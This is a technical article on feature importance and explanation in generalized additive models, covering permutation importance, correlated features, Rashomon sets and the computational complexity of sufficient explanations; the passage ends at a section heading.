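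Even this remedy can hide an interaction. For the two risk factors at 50%, half of the interaction is ±0.125. Adding it to a main effect of ±0.25 gives a contribution of size 0.375 for half of the people and 0.125 for the other half. The average size is 0.25, the same as for the main effect alone. Dividing the variance instead of the contributions avoids this problem. Each factor then receives the third of the variance due to its main effect and half of the third due to the interaction, for a total of 50%. This share lies between the factor's first-order index of 33% and its total index of 67%.

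### Permutation importance

The measures so far use only the model and its inputs, so they show how much a term moves the predictions, not whether it improves them. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, measures lost accuracy:

1. Compute the model's error on a dataset.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case receives the value of a random other case.
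3. Compute the error again. The increase is the feature's importance.

The difference matters when a model has fitted noise. A term fitted to noise can have large contributions, but shuffling its feature on new data does not increase the error on average. In InterpretML's example of predicting people's incomes, one feature is a survey weight, the number of people a respondent represents. Its mean absolute contribution is 0.125, more than twice that of race (0.058). This score alone cannot show whether the survey weight helps to predict income.

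Suppose the outcome is exactly the product of two risk factors, each present in 50% of people. Shuffling the first factor changes a person's prediction only if they have the second factor and the new value differs from the old one. This happens for a quarter of people, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The first factor's main effect and its interaction with the second together have a variance of 0.125, half the increase in error.

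Bénard and colleagues prove that this factor of two holds whenever the features are independent and the loss is squared error, given enough data. A model trained without the feature would predict the average over the feature's possible values. When the feature is shuffled, the original model instead predicts from a wrong value, which doubles the increase in error. Bénard and colleagues also found three different definitions of permutation importance in popular software for random forests. One of these, in the package randomForestSRC, averages the trees' predictions after shuffling the feature separately for each tree, which removes the doubling.

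### When features depend on one another

With correlated features, the main effects in Hooker's decomposition can correlate too, so the terms' variances no longer add up to the variance of the score. The difference is twice the sum of the covariances over all pairs of terms.

In the earlier population, 40% of people have both risk factors, 40% have neither, 10% have only the first and 10% have only the second. The purified main effects each have a variance of 0.0625, and the purified interaction has a variance of 0.04. These add up to 0.165, but the score's variance is 0.24. The remaining 0.075 is twice the covariance of the main effects.

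*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* solves this by adding to each term's variance its covariances with the other terms. Each main effect then gets 0.0625 + 0.0375 = 0.1, or 42% of the score's variance, and the interaction gets 17%. The ratio from *GAMI-Net* gives 38%, 38% and 24% for the same terms. These shares also add up to 100%, but only because the ratio divides by the sum of the terms' variances, which leaves out the covariance.

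For models with only main effects, Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024), in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*, derive the same rule from Shapley values. They add the terms one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each increases the variance of the sum. A term adds its own variance plus twice its covariance with every term already present. Since it comes after any given other term in half of the orders, its average is

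$$V(f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(f_i, F).$$

This makes the calculation fast even with many features. In a simulation with 150 features, only four of which had an effect, those four and no others had shares above 1% at all four levels of correlation tested. Significance tests at the 5% level also selected at least nine irrelevant features each time. About seven of the 146 irrelevant features would be expected to pass by chance.

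When covariances are included, shares can be negative or exceed 100%. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) acknowledges that this makes them harder to interpret. Suppose a risk score is twice a patient's age minus the dose of a protective drug, both standardised, and older patients tend to take more of the drug (a correlation of 0.8). Age's share of the variance is then 133% and the drug's is −33%. The drug's share is negative because the drug offsets some of the differences in risk that age creates. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti compare such terms to investments that hedge a risk.

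They also suggest removing features with negligible shares, but this isn't always safe. Let $x_1$ be a measurement that contains an error and $x_2$ a separate record of that error, so that $F = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the true value. If the error is unrelated to the true value, $x_2$ has no covariance with the score and its share is zero, but removing it would leave the error in every prediction. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) call features like $x_2$ suppressors and consider it a false positive when a method gives them importance. The mean absolute contribution does give $x_2$ importance. This is misleading if it is taken to mean that $x_2$ predicts the outcome by itself, but the model does need $x_2$.

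Dependence also changes the meaning of permutation importance. In the 40/40/10/10 population, shuffling one factor still raises the squared error by 0.25, as it did when the factors were independent. But a model retrained without the factor would lose only 0.08, compared with 0.125 before, because the other factor now partly reveals the missing one. Bénard and colleagues split permutation importance into three parts, which for this example are:

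| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Explained variance lost without the factor | 0.08 |
| The same loss if the factor were independent of the other | 0.125 |
| Shift in the average prediction caused by shuffling | 0.045 |

They think the third part has no clear meaning as a measure of importance. Shuffling can also create combinations of values that never occur, such as houses in the sea, where the model's predictions are unreliable. They therefore propose the Sobol-MDA, which estimates only the first part. It removes a feature's splits from the trees of a random forest and recomputes the predictions from the training data, without retraining the forest.

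Which measure is better depends on the purpose. If two strong predictors are nearly identical, the first part is low for both. The low values suit someone who wants a short list of features and should drop one of the two, but they would mislead an expert who wants to know everything related to the outcome and should keep both.

### Groups of features

Bosschieter and colleagues propose scoring related features together. For each case, they add up the contributions of all the terms in a group, and they then average the absolute values of these sums:

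$$I_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{S \in G} f_S(x_S^{(t)})\Big|$$

A group can include interactions, and computing its score requires no retraining. The score cannot exceed the sum of the individual scores, and it is lower whenever contributions cancel. In InterpretML's income data, two encodings of education score 0.107 and 0.435 separately and 0.515 together, so their contributions rarely cancel. The individual scores of five social features, including marital status and gender, add up to 1.57, but the group scores 1.28.

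Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data with two features, $x$ and $z$:

| Relation between the features | Group score |
|---|---|
| $z$ is a copy of $x$ | The sum of the two individual scores |
| Opposite effects, independent | Slightly above each individual score, far below their sum |
| Opposite effects, strongly correlated | Below each individual score |

In the first experiment, the EBM split the effect equally between the two copies. As the correlation varied, the individual scores changed but the group score stayed constant. This stability is the main advantage of the group score, because each feature in a correlated group can look weak alone.

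In the third experiment, the label was 1 whenever $x$ exceeded $z$, so it depended only on these two features. Yet their group score was low, because their contributions nearly cancelled in most cases. A low group score therefore does not mean that the features are useless for prediction. The 2025 preprint suggested expressing a group's importance as a percentage of the score for all features together, but in this experiment each feature alone would have more than 100%. The 2026 version no longer recommends this comparison.

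The first medical application concerned symptoms of depression in adolescents. The data came from 1,396 visits by 521 participants and included 154 features in nine groups. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five groups scored higher than it did. The life events and trauma group scored highest, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of its features are highly correlated, so each received only a small part of their joint effect.

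A grouped version of SHAP and two permutation methods ranked the same two groups highest, life events and personality traits, though not always in the same order. The methods disagreed more about the other groups. Tests of reasoning, memory and attention ranked third by group importance and grouped SHAP, but fifth and seventh by the permutation methods. The model was almost as accurate when trained on only the top three groups as when trained on all nine. The other six groups had sizeable scores in the full model, but they added little information that the top three did not already contain.

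The second application predicted whether 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania would die within 90 days of a hip replacement. A group of neighbourhood characteristics, such as household income, education and internet access, scored about eight times as high as race and higher than age and sex combined. Bosschieter and colleagues caution that these scores describe the model, not the causes of death.

The comparison also sets a group of at least eight neighbourhood measures against single features. Weak contributions add up in a group's importance score. Twelve independent features that each move the model's score up or down by 1 have a group importance score of about 2.7, so the group would outrank a single feature that moves the model's score by 2. Bosschieter and colleagues argue that the number of features doesn't artificially inflate a group's importance score, which is true of features that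 contribute nothing. Some of the neighbourhood terms may also reflect noise, because only 0.3% of the patients, roughly 300 people, died. Shuffling the whole group's values among new patients would show how much the group improves the predictions.

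## Correlated features and equally accurate models

An importance score describes one trained model. Another model trained on the same data can predict equally well and have quite different scores, usually because several features carry the same information. Purification cannot resolve the difference, because it only determines how a single function is written, and these models are different functions that agree on nearly all the data.

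### Concurvity

Suppose a table of patients contains the same standardised measurement twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the outcome equals this measurement. Every function of the form $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ then fits perfectly. With $a = 1$, the whole prediction comes from the first copy, and with $a = 0.5$, half comes from each. With $a = 6$, both copies have large contributions that mostly cancel. These functions give different predictions only for a patient whose two copies differ, and the data contain no such patient.

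Statisticians call the general condition concurvity. As Zhang and colleagues define it, feature $i$ has concurvity with the others if there are functions for which

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

For any number $\Delta$, we can then add $\Delta h_i$ to the component of feature $i$ and subtract $\Delta h_j$ from the component of each other feature $j$ while hardly changing the predictions.

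Concurvity can arise even when the features are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a normally distributed $x_1$ and its absolute value, $x_2 = |x_1|$. Their correlation is zero, but a component that takes the absolute value of $x_1$ reproduces $x_2$ exactly. More flexible components make such matches more likely. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a large enough network can create concurvity in any finite sample by interpolating the other features' values.

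### An experiment with seven features

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with simulated data. Features 1, 2 and 3 are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the others depend on them:

$$x_4 = x_2^3 + x_3^2, \quad x_5 = x_3^2, \quad x_6 = x_2^2 + x_4^2, \quad x_7 = x_1x_2$$

Each of these four also has a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The outcome is

$$y = 2x_1^2 + x_5^3 + 2\sin(x_6) + \text{noise},$$

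where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained neural additive models on different sets of features, five times each:

| Features | Test error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

Only features 1, 5 and 6 appear in the formula for $y$, but feature 3 can replace feature 5 because $x_5^3$ nearly equals $x_3^6$. With perfectly fitted curves, the swap would raise the error only from 0.500 to about 0.503. The measured gap of 0.011 is about as large as the variation between training runs.

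The two models still lead to different explanations of the outcome. In one, feature 5 raises the outcome and feature 3 is absent. In the other, feature 5 is absent, and feature 3 has almost no effect until it gets close to 1, where its effect becomes steep. The second explanation isn't simply wrong, because feature 5 was generated from feature 3.

### Sharing the credit or picking one feature

The training method determines which of several equally accurate models the analyst gets, often without the analyst noticing. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) describes the EBM's even split of importance between identical features as a design choice and contrasts it with methods meant to give all the importance to one feature.

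For the two copies above, a penalty on squared size is proportional to $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.5$, so it splits the effect equally between them. Sparse additive models penalise the sum of the sizes, $|a| + |1-a|$. This sum is 11 for the cancelling solution with $a = 6$ but 1 for every $a$ from 0 to 1, so the penalty does not determine whether the model shares the effect or picks one copy. Backfitting then assigns the effect to whichever copy it updates first. If $x_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $x_1$, the tie disappears and the penalty favours $x_1$.

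Importance scores can mislead when features are correlated. If a model spreads an effect across a group of correlated features, each one can look weak, a problem that group scores address. If the model uses only one of them, that feature gets a high score and the others get zero, although any of them could have taken its place.

### Penalising correlated components

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training of neural additive models that discourages the components from moving together:

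$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

This is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of the $p$ components. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda R$.

In one test, the outcome was equal to $x_1$, and $x_2$ was a second feature. When $x_2$ was an exact copy of $x_1$, the unpenalised models used both features, while the penalised models mostly used one, and which one they used depended on the random starting weights. When the correlation between the features was 0.9, the penalised models chose $x_1$, the correct feature, more often.

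The penalty also helped with a forecasting model that adds a daily and a weekly cycle, each built from waves of different frequencies. The seventh wave of the weekly cycle repeats every day, so both cycles can represent a daily pattern. With 400 waves each, the cycles developed rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out. The penalty removed most of these oscillations and hardly reduced the accuracy.

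Siems and colleagues trained 60 models on California house prices with the penalty and 60 without, varying only the starting weights. Without the penalty, importance scores varied widely between models, especially for strongly correlated features such as the number of households and the number of bedrooms. The contributions of households and population were large but mostly cancelled each other out. With the penalty, both contributions became small, and importance scores varied less overall. The score of median income, which has little correlation with the other features, barely changed.

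This stability came with a roughly 10% increase in typical error, from 0.58 to 0.64. It was also incomplete for pairs such as latitude and longitude, whose penalised importances formed two clusters because some models relied more on one feature and some on the other. A single penalised model therefore makes the difference in importance between two such features look clearer than the data justify.

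Zero correlation between the components doesn't guarantee that the model uses only one of the features. Suppose two identical features divide patients into four equally large groups, and the effects to be learned are −3, −1, 1 and 3. One feature's component can contribute −3, 0, 0 and 3, and the other's 0, −1, 1 and 0. The components add up to the right effects and have zero correlation, so the penalty is zero, but the credit is still split arbitrarily between the features.

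Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in training. They generated data from

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

where the features have a correlation of 0.9. Stronger penalties made the two learned curves less correlated, but the curves still depended on each other in a nonlinear way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the separate contribution of each feature remains hard to make out, and they suggest penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence.

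It is less clear from their example what the right curves would be. They describe both individual effects as sloping downward, but the same function can also be written as $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.5|x_1 - x_2|$, in which both slope upward. The model they trained also has no interaction term, so it could not have recovered the function exactly. The example does show that uncorrelated components can still be dependent.

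### Nine ways to fit the same data

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine kinds of additive model without interactions on ten datasets. The four best were EBMs, boosted trees with a single split each, splines, and FLAM, a method that favours flat curves with few jumps. Their average scores for ranking positive cases above negative ones were all between 86.4% and 86.6%.

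The models' curves differed much more than their accuracy. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, splines showed a strong effect of race. A variant of the EBM that improves the most useful feature at each step showed almost none, although it was about as accurate. Chang and colleagues explain that this variant can express the effect of race through correlated features, so an auditor who saw only this model might conclude that the data contain no racial bias.

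They also found that the variant predicted worse for some small groups. Its loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the variant did better for the 11 Native American defendants.

Chang and colleagues used two measures of how faithfully a model reflects patterns in the data. For the first, they trained each method on several random halves of a dataset and averaged the predictions. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so the remaining error comes mainly from what the method systematically misses and from noise in the outcomes. The single-split trees did best among the most accurate methods. But this measure depends only on predictions, so it cannot detect credit given to the wrong feature.

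The second measure compares the curves themselves. Chang and colleagues fitted five kinds of additive model to real data and used each to generate new labels, so that they knew the true curves. They then trained all the methods on these labels and scored how closely the curves matched, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. Since each method tends to do well on data from its own kind, they kept the lowest of a method's five scores. These are averages over six datasets:

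| Method | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| FLAM | 53.8 |
| Boosted trees with one split | 52.2 |
| EBM | 38.1 |
| Splines | 35.1 |
| EBM variant that picks the best feature | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.3 |

Another comparison used patterns with known causes. In intensive care data, someone had replaced missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk drops sharply at 332. The EBM and FLAM showed the drop, but splines smoothed it away. But trees can also produce jumps that aren't there. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the EBM and the single-split trees still learned an abrupt jump at 225.

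Chang and colleagues recommended tree-based models on balance. Their comparison predates most of the neural methods, but it is still good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to which curves to believe. Di Cecco suggests that if two fitting procedures disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. However, when concurvity is strong, both may have finished training and still disagree.

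### The set of near-optimal models

An analyst can study every model whose loss is below some threshold $\theta$, such as 1% above the lowest achievable, instead of relying on a single model. These models form the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and refers to the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

A small calculation shows how correlation enlarges the set. Let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1, where both features are standardised and have correlation $\rho$. If a model's weights differ from the true ones by $d_1$ and $d_2$, its mean squared error rises by $d_1^2 + 2\rho d_1d_2 + d_2^2$. A rise of at most 0.01, or 1%, allows these weights:

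| Correlation | Weight of $x_1$ in near-optimal models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 to 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 to 1.71 |
| 0.999 | −1.24 to 3.24 |

At a correlation of 0.999, even the sign of the effect is uncertain. More noise also widens the ranges, because a 1% tolerance on a larger error allows larger deviations. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) likewise attributes the existence of many good models to noise.

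With two weights, the set is an ellipse that becomes long and thin as the correlation grows. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, extend this to models with many features:

1. Divide each feature into intervals and give each interval its own contribution. The model is then a list of numbers, $\omega$.
2. Find the best model, $\omega^*$. Near it, the loss is approximately $L(\omega^*) + \frac12(\omega-\omega^*)^\top H(\omega-\omega^*)$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The models with a loss of at most $\theta$ therefore form roughly an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse.
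3. Adjust the ellipsoid to make it as large as possible, and penalise it when models sampled from it exceed the threshold.
4. To study simpler models, merge neighbouring intervals. This cuts the ellipsoid with a plane, and the cut is again an ellipsoid.

Fitting an ellipsoid took between 5 and 18 minutes on three datasets, but each cut took less than a thousandth of a second.

A feature's importance then becomes a range, from its minimum to its maximum mean absolute contribution across the models in the set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced such ranges under the name model class reliance. A high minimum means that every good model relies heavily on the feature, and a low maximum means that none does. In a diabetes dataset, glucose had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum, so it is important whichever good model one chooses. Body mass index and age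 also had high minimums.

The ellipsoid can also show whether a dip or jump in a curve is reliable. Zhong and colleagues noticed a deep dip near 330 in the curve for the oxygen measurement. The curve dropped there in 7,012 of 10,000 sampled models, but in some of the others it jumped upward. The interval around the dip contained only about 0.01% of the patients, so even a large change in the curve there barely affected the loss.

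These ranges depend on the threshold, which is set at 1% by convention. They may also be too narrow, because the ellipsoid lies almost entirely inside the true set and excludes some good models.

Separate ranges also don't show how features trade off against each other. At a correlation of 0.99, a model in the table can give $x_1$ a weight of 1.71 only if it gives $x_2$ about 0.30, but a reader who saw only the two ranges could conclude that both weights can be high together. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps the whole importance vector of each good model, so a plot of two features shows whether one can replace the other. In simulated data with 1,000 correlated features, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found that features 599 and 600 had similar importance scores and were almost interchangeable across 1,000 near-optimal models.

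### Interactions that stand in for curves

An interaction can also substitute for a curved main effect, because the product $x_1x_2$ is close to $x_1^2$ when $x_2$ is close to $x_1$. For standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the product explains about 90% of the variance of $x_1^2$.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) calls interaction terms that result from correlated features spurious interactions, and discourages strongly correlated features from appearing in the same rule. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) warn that spurious interactions occur in large psychological experiments. In a simulation from their 2015 preprint, *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, the outcome was a curved function of one feature alone, but a regression with straight-line main effects found a highly significant interaction between that feature and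 a correlated one. According to *Interacting With Curves*, the rate of such false positives can reach 100% in realistic situations.

Fitting smooth main effects before interactions solved the problem in the simulation, and EBMs also use this order. But when the preprint's simulated data contained a true interaction, the smooth curves absorbed part of it, which made the interaction harder to detect.

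How much pair terms widen the importance ranges depends on whether the analyst purifies the models. Let the outcome be $x_1^2$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and let the features have a correlation of 0.9. Among quadratic models within 1% of the lowest error, the weight of $x_1^2$ has these ranges:

| Models | Weight of $x_1^2$ |
|---|---|
| A curve for each feature | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| The same, plus the product $x_1x_2$ | 0.63 to 1.37 |
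| The same, after purification | 0.88 to 1.12 |

The product triples the width of the range, and purification with Hooker's weights completely undoes this. A purified interaction is uncorrelated with every main effect, so an error in one cannot compensate for an error in the other. But purification can still credit the wrong feature. If a model uses $x_1x_2$ in place of $x_1^2$, purification turns nearly all of the product into two equal curves, one for $x_1$ and one for $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect.

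If the loss threshold stays fixed, allowing pairwise interactions can only add models to the set. If the threshold is instead defined as 1% above the best model's loss, and a real interaction lowers that loss considerably, all the models without interactions may drop out.

Recent studies describe variety among models with interactions but do not measure how much the interactions add to it. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained EBMs on bicycle rentals with 92 settings and found that they predicted about equally well. Every model included one, two or three feature pairs, so the study did not compare them with models that had only main effects. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) compares scores for pairs as well as single features across near-optimal models.

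A range computed for additive models also leaves out every other kind of model. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) search for near-optimal models across several classes at once, such as linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Training every candidate would take too long, so their method predicts each candidate's error from those already trained, then trains the one that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between classes. A feature that every good additive model needs may therefore be unnecessary in a good model of another class.

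## What the terms guarantee about a decision

An importance score compares a feature's value with a baseline. A loan applicant cannot learn from it which facts settled the bank's decision regardless of the rest of the form. Researchers who study explanations with mathematical guarantees call a set of features a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. The range may cover every value a feature can have, or only a small interval around the current one.

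The set of all features is always sufficient, so the useful explanations are the small ones. A smallest explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest possible features. An irreducible explanation meets a weaker condition. Removing any of its features would break the guarantee, but a different sufficient set might be smaller.

### Contributions and possible losses

Suppose that a bank's model has only main effects and a constant of 0.2, and approves a loan if the score is at least 0. For one applicant, the terms are:

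| Feature | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Savings | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Age of the account | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | 0.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The score is 1.5, so the bank approves the loan with a margin of 1.5. For each feature, the last column shows how far the score could fall if that feature took its worst value.

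This applicant has missed an average number of payments, so the feature contributes nothing to the score, and an importance vector measured from the data average gives it zero. But a worse payment record could lower the score by 2.5, enough on its own to overturn the approval. Every sufficient explanation must therefore include missed payments. Fixing income and savings, the two features with the largest contributions, does not guarantee approval, because the score could still fall to −1.5.

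A large contribution in favour of a decision implies a large possible loss, provided the range covers all the data. Each component function averages zero, so its lowest value is at most zero, and a feature that contributes +0.9 can lose at least 0.9. The possible loss can also be large when the contribution is small.

In this literature, a feature is relevant to a decision if at least one irreducible explanation contains it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero, as missed payments do here, and that irrelevant features can have a nonzero one. The second case would arise in the loan model if we added a feature whose contribution of +0.05 can fall by at most 0.08, and lowered the constant to keep the margin at 1.5. Leaving this feature free would reduce the margin by so little that no irreducible explanation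 would contain it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples with numerical outputs in which the relevant feature scores zero and the others do not.

Both papers conclude that Shapley values mislead people who make decisions, which is true if those people read the values as a list of the features that settle the outcome. But if they read them as a comparison with the average applicant, zero is the correct value for missed payments.

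### Sorting the features

When a model has only main effects, a short procedure finds a smallest explanation:

1. Compute the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold.
2. For each feature, compute the possible loss.
3. Sort the features from the smallest loss to the largest.
4. Free the features in this order for as long as their total loss stays within the margin. The remaining features are the explanation.

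For the loan applicant, freeing the age of the account and savings can lower the score by at most 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is within the margin. The explanation is therefore income and missed payments, and with these two fixed the score cannot fall below 0.1. No smaller explanation exists, because it would free at least three features. Even the three with the smallest effects (the age of the account, savings and income) can together lower the score by 2.8, which exceeds the margin.

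The order in which a search tries to free features can change the size of the explanation. If the search frees income first, that uses up 1.4 of the margin, and too little remains to free any other feature. The resulting explanation consists of savings, the age of the account and missed payments. It is irreducible, but it has three features instead of two.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, developed this procedure for linear classifiers and for naive Bayes, which adds up the log-probabilities of separate pieces of evidence. The task resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, which is hard in general. Here the items are features, and all have the same value because each counts equally towards the size of the explanation, so taking the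 lightest first is optimal. The problem would be hard again if a bank preferred to keep some features out of its explanations more than others.

In one example, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the person likes each of four stations. It predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56, and the possible losses for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. The last two losses add up to 2.49, which is less than the margin, so the listener's answers for the first two stations guarantee the prediction. The listener likes the third station, which is strong evidence against the prediction because 34% of older listeners like it but only 2% of young ones do. Its possible loss is 0 because the feature is already at its worst value for the prediction.

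*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the predicted class. If the loan score is the log-odds of repayment, fixing income and missed payments guarantees approval, but the estimated probability of repayment could still fall from 82% to 52%. For a numerical prediction, one can instead require the output to stay within a chosen tolerance. With more than two classes, an explanation has to keep the predicted class's score above that of every other class. A single sorted list of features may then not be enough, because letting a feature vary can reduce the predicted class's lead slightly over one class and greatly over another.

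### Finding the worst value of a neural network

The procedure needs the lowest value of every component function. For a table of values, this is the smallest entry. For a spline, checking the ends of each segment and the turning points is enough. A neural network has no such shortcut, and evaluating it at many points can miss a narrow dip.

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays above a given number throughout a range of inputs. For each feature's network, they repeatedly halve the interval that contains the lowest output. They stop when the intervals are narrow enough to sort the features, without needing the exact minimum. A binary search through the sorted list then finds how many features have to stay fixed.

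They compared this with greedy search, which starts from all the features and tries to free them one by one. Greedy search needs no sorting but guarantees only an irreducible explanation. On breast cancer data with 30 features, their explanations averaged 4.0 features. Greedy search averaged more than 16, both when it went through the features in a fixed order and when it started with those the output was least sensitive to. On home-equity loan data, the averages were 5.6 for their method and 9.5 for the better of the two greedy searches. Their method was much faster on two of the three datasets but slower on the home-equity data.

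They also replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced evaluations, which is roughly how people plot a component function. This cut the time per explanation from several minutes to about five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the home-equity data. A plotted curve is therefore a weak basis for a guarantee, even though some of the failures may reflect the verifier's time limits or numerical tolerances rather than real counterexamples.

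### Which questions are hard

Sorting is fast, but other questions about the same model can be much harder. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Such problems are usually feasible.
- NP: a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If changing three features can overturn a decision, a single example proves it.
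- coNP: a "no" has a proof that is quick to check. One counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient.
- #P: the task is to count the solutions instead of finding one, for example to count how many inputs keep the decision.
- $\Sigma_2^P$: the problem nests one search in another, as in "is there a small set such that every completion keeps the decision?"

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem that is hard for one of the last four classes, and most researchers believe none exists.

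*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classifies several questions for models with only main effects. Besides sufficient sets, it covers the smallest change, which is the fewest features whose values would have to change to overturn the decision. For the loan applicant, the smallest change involves only missed payments. The paper also covers whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it cannot change the decision for any input.

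| Inputs | Components | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest change | Redundancy | Shapley values for the score | Shapley values for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few listed values | Any | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Large range of whole numbers | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Large range of whole numbers | Networks, boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
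| Continuous | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Continuous | Networks, boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Shapley values are much easier to compute for the score than for the class. For the score, the calculation treats each term separately and needs only the term's average. The class depends on whether the score passes a threshold, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. If each feature has only a few listed values, rounding the model's coefficients to limited precision makes the calculation feasible again.

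Checking whether a feature is redundant, meaning that changing it never changes the decision, is easy for splines with continuous inputs. Unless the model always makes the same decision, a feature can be redundant only if its curve is flat. With discrete inputs, a feature can shift the score slightly without ever moving it across the decision threshold, and ruling this out may require checking very many combinations of input values.

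The entries for boosted trees seem to overstate how hard the problems are. An EBM stores each main effect as a table with one value per interval, and the number of intervals is at most one more than the number of splits, so the lowest value can be found by checking each interval once. By this argument, smallest sufficient sets, smallest changes and Shapley values for the score can be computed in polynomial time. The hardness results make sense for neural networks, whose number of bends can grow exponentially with depth.

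Some questions are easier to answer for a sum of separate networks than for a single large network. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), finding a smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time for a linear classifier with yes/no inputs, is NP-complete for a decision tree and is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for a multilayer network. For a neural additive model, it can be done with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier. However, checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete for both neural additive models and multilayer networks when inputs are continuous, so the additive form does not help with that check.

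### Why sorting fails with interactions

Sorting works because the losses of separate features add up, but they may not when features interact. Suppose a model raises an alarm if the product of two risk factors, each 0 or 1, is at least 0.5. For a person with neither factor, changing one leaves the product at 0, so each feature's separate loss is 0. Sorting would therefore free both features, but changing both sets off the alarm. For a person with both factors, the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss, because changing either factor or both lowers the product by 1.

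Pair interactions make it hard to check whether even a single set of features guarantees a decision, including when all features are yes/no. With only main effects, the lowest score of a yes/no model is the sum of its terms' lowest values. With pair terms, finding the lowest score can require solving an NP-hard problem, such as dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut. Each point becomes a feature that records its group, and each link becomes a pair term that lowers the score by 1 if its two ends are in different groups. The lowest possible score then depends on the largest number of links that any division cuts.

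Refaeli and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for some fixed order, finding a smallest explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for an unrestricted neural network. Their proof turns a logical formula into an additive model. Each clause of the formula lists a few conditions, and the formula is true if all the conditions in at least one clause hold. Each clause becomes a component function worth 1 if its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The constant is −0.5, so the score is positive exactly when the formula is true.

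The published proof has a gap. It starts from formulas in which each clause has at most a fixed number of conditions and one clause contains every variable. Such a formula has at most that fixed number of variables, so it can be solved quickly by trying every set. The theorem may still be true. The link-cutting argument still shows that finding a smallest explanation is at least coNP-hard for models with pairs, because checking whether the empty set is sufficient is a special case.

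### Strong sufficiency

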